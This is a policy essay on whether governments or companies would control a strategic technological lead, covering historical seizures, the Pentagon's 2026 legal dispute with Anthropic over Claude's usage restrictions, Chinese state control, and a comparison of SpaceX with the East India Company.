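The most extreme option is for the government to seize a company. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railroads under a law Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. In April 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills without such a law, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The president may already have the legal authority to seize Starlink, though no president has tried this with a satellite network. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take control of radio stations in a war or national emergency, with compensation for the owners.

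A government would find it easier to seize an AI model than a launch business. With the weights and a suitable data center, it could run the model the next day, though the model would be out of date within months. A seized rocket factory would keep its value for longer, but only if thousands of engineers and suppliers kept working.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The government has already tested several of these powers on Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude unsafe.

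On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

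Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. SpaceX is a large defense contractor, so it couldn't have rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May if the government had enforced the ban as written.

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She found that Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's copy of Claude or enforce its restrictions technically. She also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company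 after calling it a risk. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

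Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, makes the best case for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that armed forces can't base their plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product. This is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to forbid other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

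On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts to settle its dispute with Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic kept its position in AI despite losing the customer.

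The Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's work in about seven months because several companies sell similar AI. It could not replace SpaceX that quickly, because no other American launch company comes close to its capacity. SpaceX can also switch Starlink off in a chosen area, whereas Anthropic couldn't switch off the Pentagon's Claude. A launch leader therefore has more power over its government than an AI leader whose rivals are a few months behind.

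### How China divides control

China's government owns the country's main launch company, CASC, so it has less need to bargain with it. CASC had 93% of the domestic launch market in 2025, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi. Private companies such as LandSpace are growing, but they use state launch sites and need state permission.

The leading Chinese AI developers are private, but the Communist Party has several ways to direct them. Many large companies have party committees, and developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. A 2017 law requires organizations to assist with intelligence work. State funds hold small "golden shares" with special rights in some companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. Ma had no realistic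 way to challenge the decision in court.

The Chinese government could probably order an AI lab and a rocket builder to work together more easily than the US government could. But it can't get a reusable rocket or more advanced chips just by ordering them, and fear of the state may discourage the kind of founder who built SpaceX. State control makes it clearer who would direct a Chinese lead, but it doesn't make that lead more likely.

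### How far the East India Company comparison holds

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX to the East India companies, which European states used to gain trade and territory in Asia from about 1600. The English company started as a trading business with a royal charter and ended up ruling much of India. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that both companies grew powerful where law was weak and governments were competing.

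SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit is comparable to the largest shares the East India companies reached in shipping between Europe and Asia. The comparison holds even though SpaceX launches mostly its own payloads, because the companies also carried mostly their own goods.

| | English East India Company | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Peak market share | At most 72%, in the 1820s | 75% to 80%, in 2025 |
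| Main barrier to competitors | A legal monopoly | Reusable rockets and demand from Starlink |
| Armed forces | About 200,000 soldiers in 1803 | None |
| Location of main operations | India, months from London by ship | The United States |
| Control | Many voting shareholders | One person with about 82% of the votes |

The comparison is strongest in explaining why governments delay restraining powerful companies. Britain hesitated to restrain the East India Company because France or the Netherlands might gain, and the United States, competing with China, has the same reason to go easy on SpaceX. Political influence also made reform harder in Britain. In the 1690s, investigators found that the company had been bribing politicians, and nearly a quarter of members of Parliament owned its stock. Musk legally spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. Parliament first put the company's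 rule in India under partial government control in 1773, but the Crown didn't take over until 1858.

The comparison with the East India Company is weaker on the company's power over people. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but they think companies can still accumulate power there. Distance may be a bigger problem for their argument. The East India Company could start a war before anyone in London heard of it, whereas American police and courts can easily reach SpaceX's factories, launch sites and managers.

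Marcuzzi and Terzi also overstate how little law applies in space. The Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for what its companies do there and requires it to authorize and supervise them. SpaceX needs a license for every launch, which the US government could withhold. The government has plenty of legal authority over the company but can't use it without harming its own space program.

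Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend reducing that dependence before it becomes harder to reverse. They suggest using government contracts to preserve competition, paying for a second launcher, working with allies to support one, appointing a public representative to the board, and buying a small stake, as the government did with Intel. The last two would do little by themselves, because SpaceX's other shareholders together hold less than 18% of the votes, and neither a minority stake nor a single director could overrule Musk without special rights. A second reliable launcher would help more, because it would make a threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts believable.

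### Who would direct the advantage

A company would control the advantage if its government couldn't replace it in time and feared falling behind a foreign rival. SpaceX is in that position now. It can decide who gets launches and at what price, and if computing moves to orbit, it could decide which AI developers grow fastest. Musk's power still depends on the government, since he can't move launch sites or rocket technology abroad without its consent.

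The government would be in charge if it had several good suppliers, as it does with AI today, or if a war made it willing to accept the downsides of taking over. A takeover would have a stronger legal basis if Congress had approved it beforehand.

A partnership is the most likely outcome in the United States, because each side has something the other can't easily get elsewhere. The government can offer permits, contracts and military protection, while the companies have the rockets, the models and the people who understand them. If Anthropic or another AI leader rented thousands of satellites from SpaceX, the partnership would have three members, and either SpaceX or the government could block the AI company's access to orbit. A partnership doesn't guarantee public control, because it could amount to a private understanding between a president and one or two company owners.

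AGI would change this balance. An AI company with a lead of several years would be as hard to replace as SpaceX is now, and could be in a stronger position than SpaceX if its AI could also build rockets. AGI could also replace the engineers whose cooperation owners and governments need today. An owner could then ignore employees who objected to an order, and a government could seize a company without worrying that its staff would quit.

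Courts might be too slow to stop either a company or a government. Judge Lin took six months to reach her final ruling on the ban, a wait Anthropic could survive at today's pace of industrial growth. If the number of factories doubled every month, a company's owner or a president could gain an overwhelming industrial lead before a judge ruled the takeover illegal.
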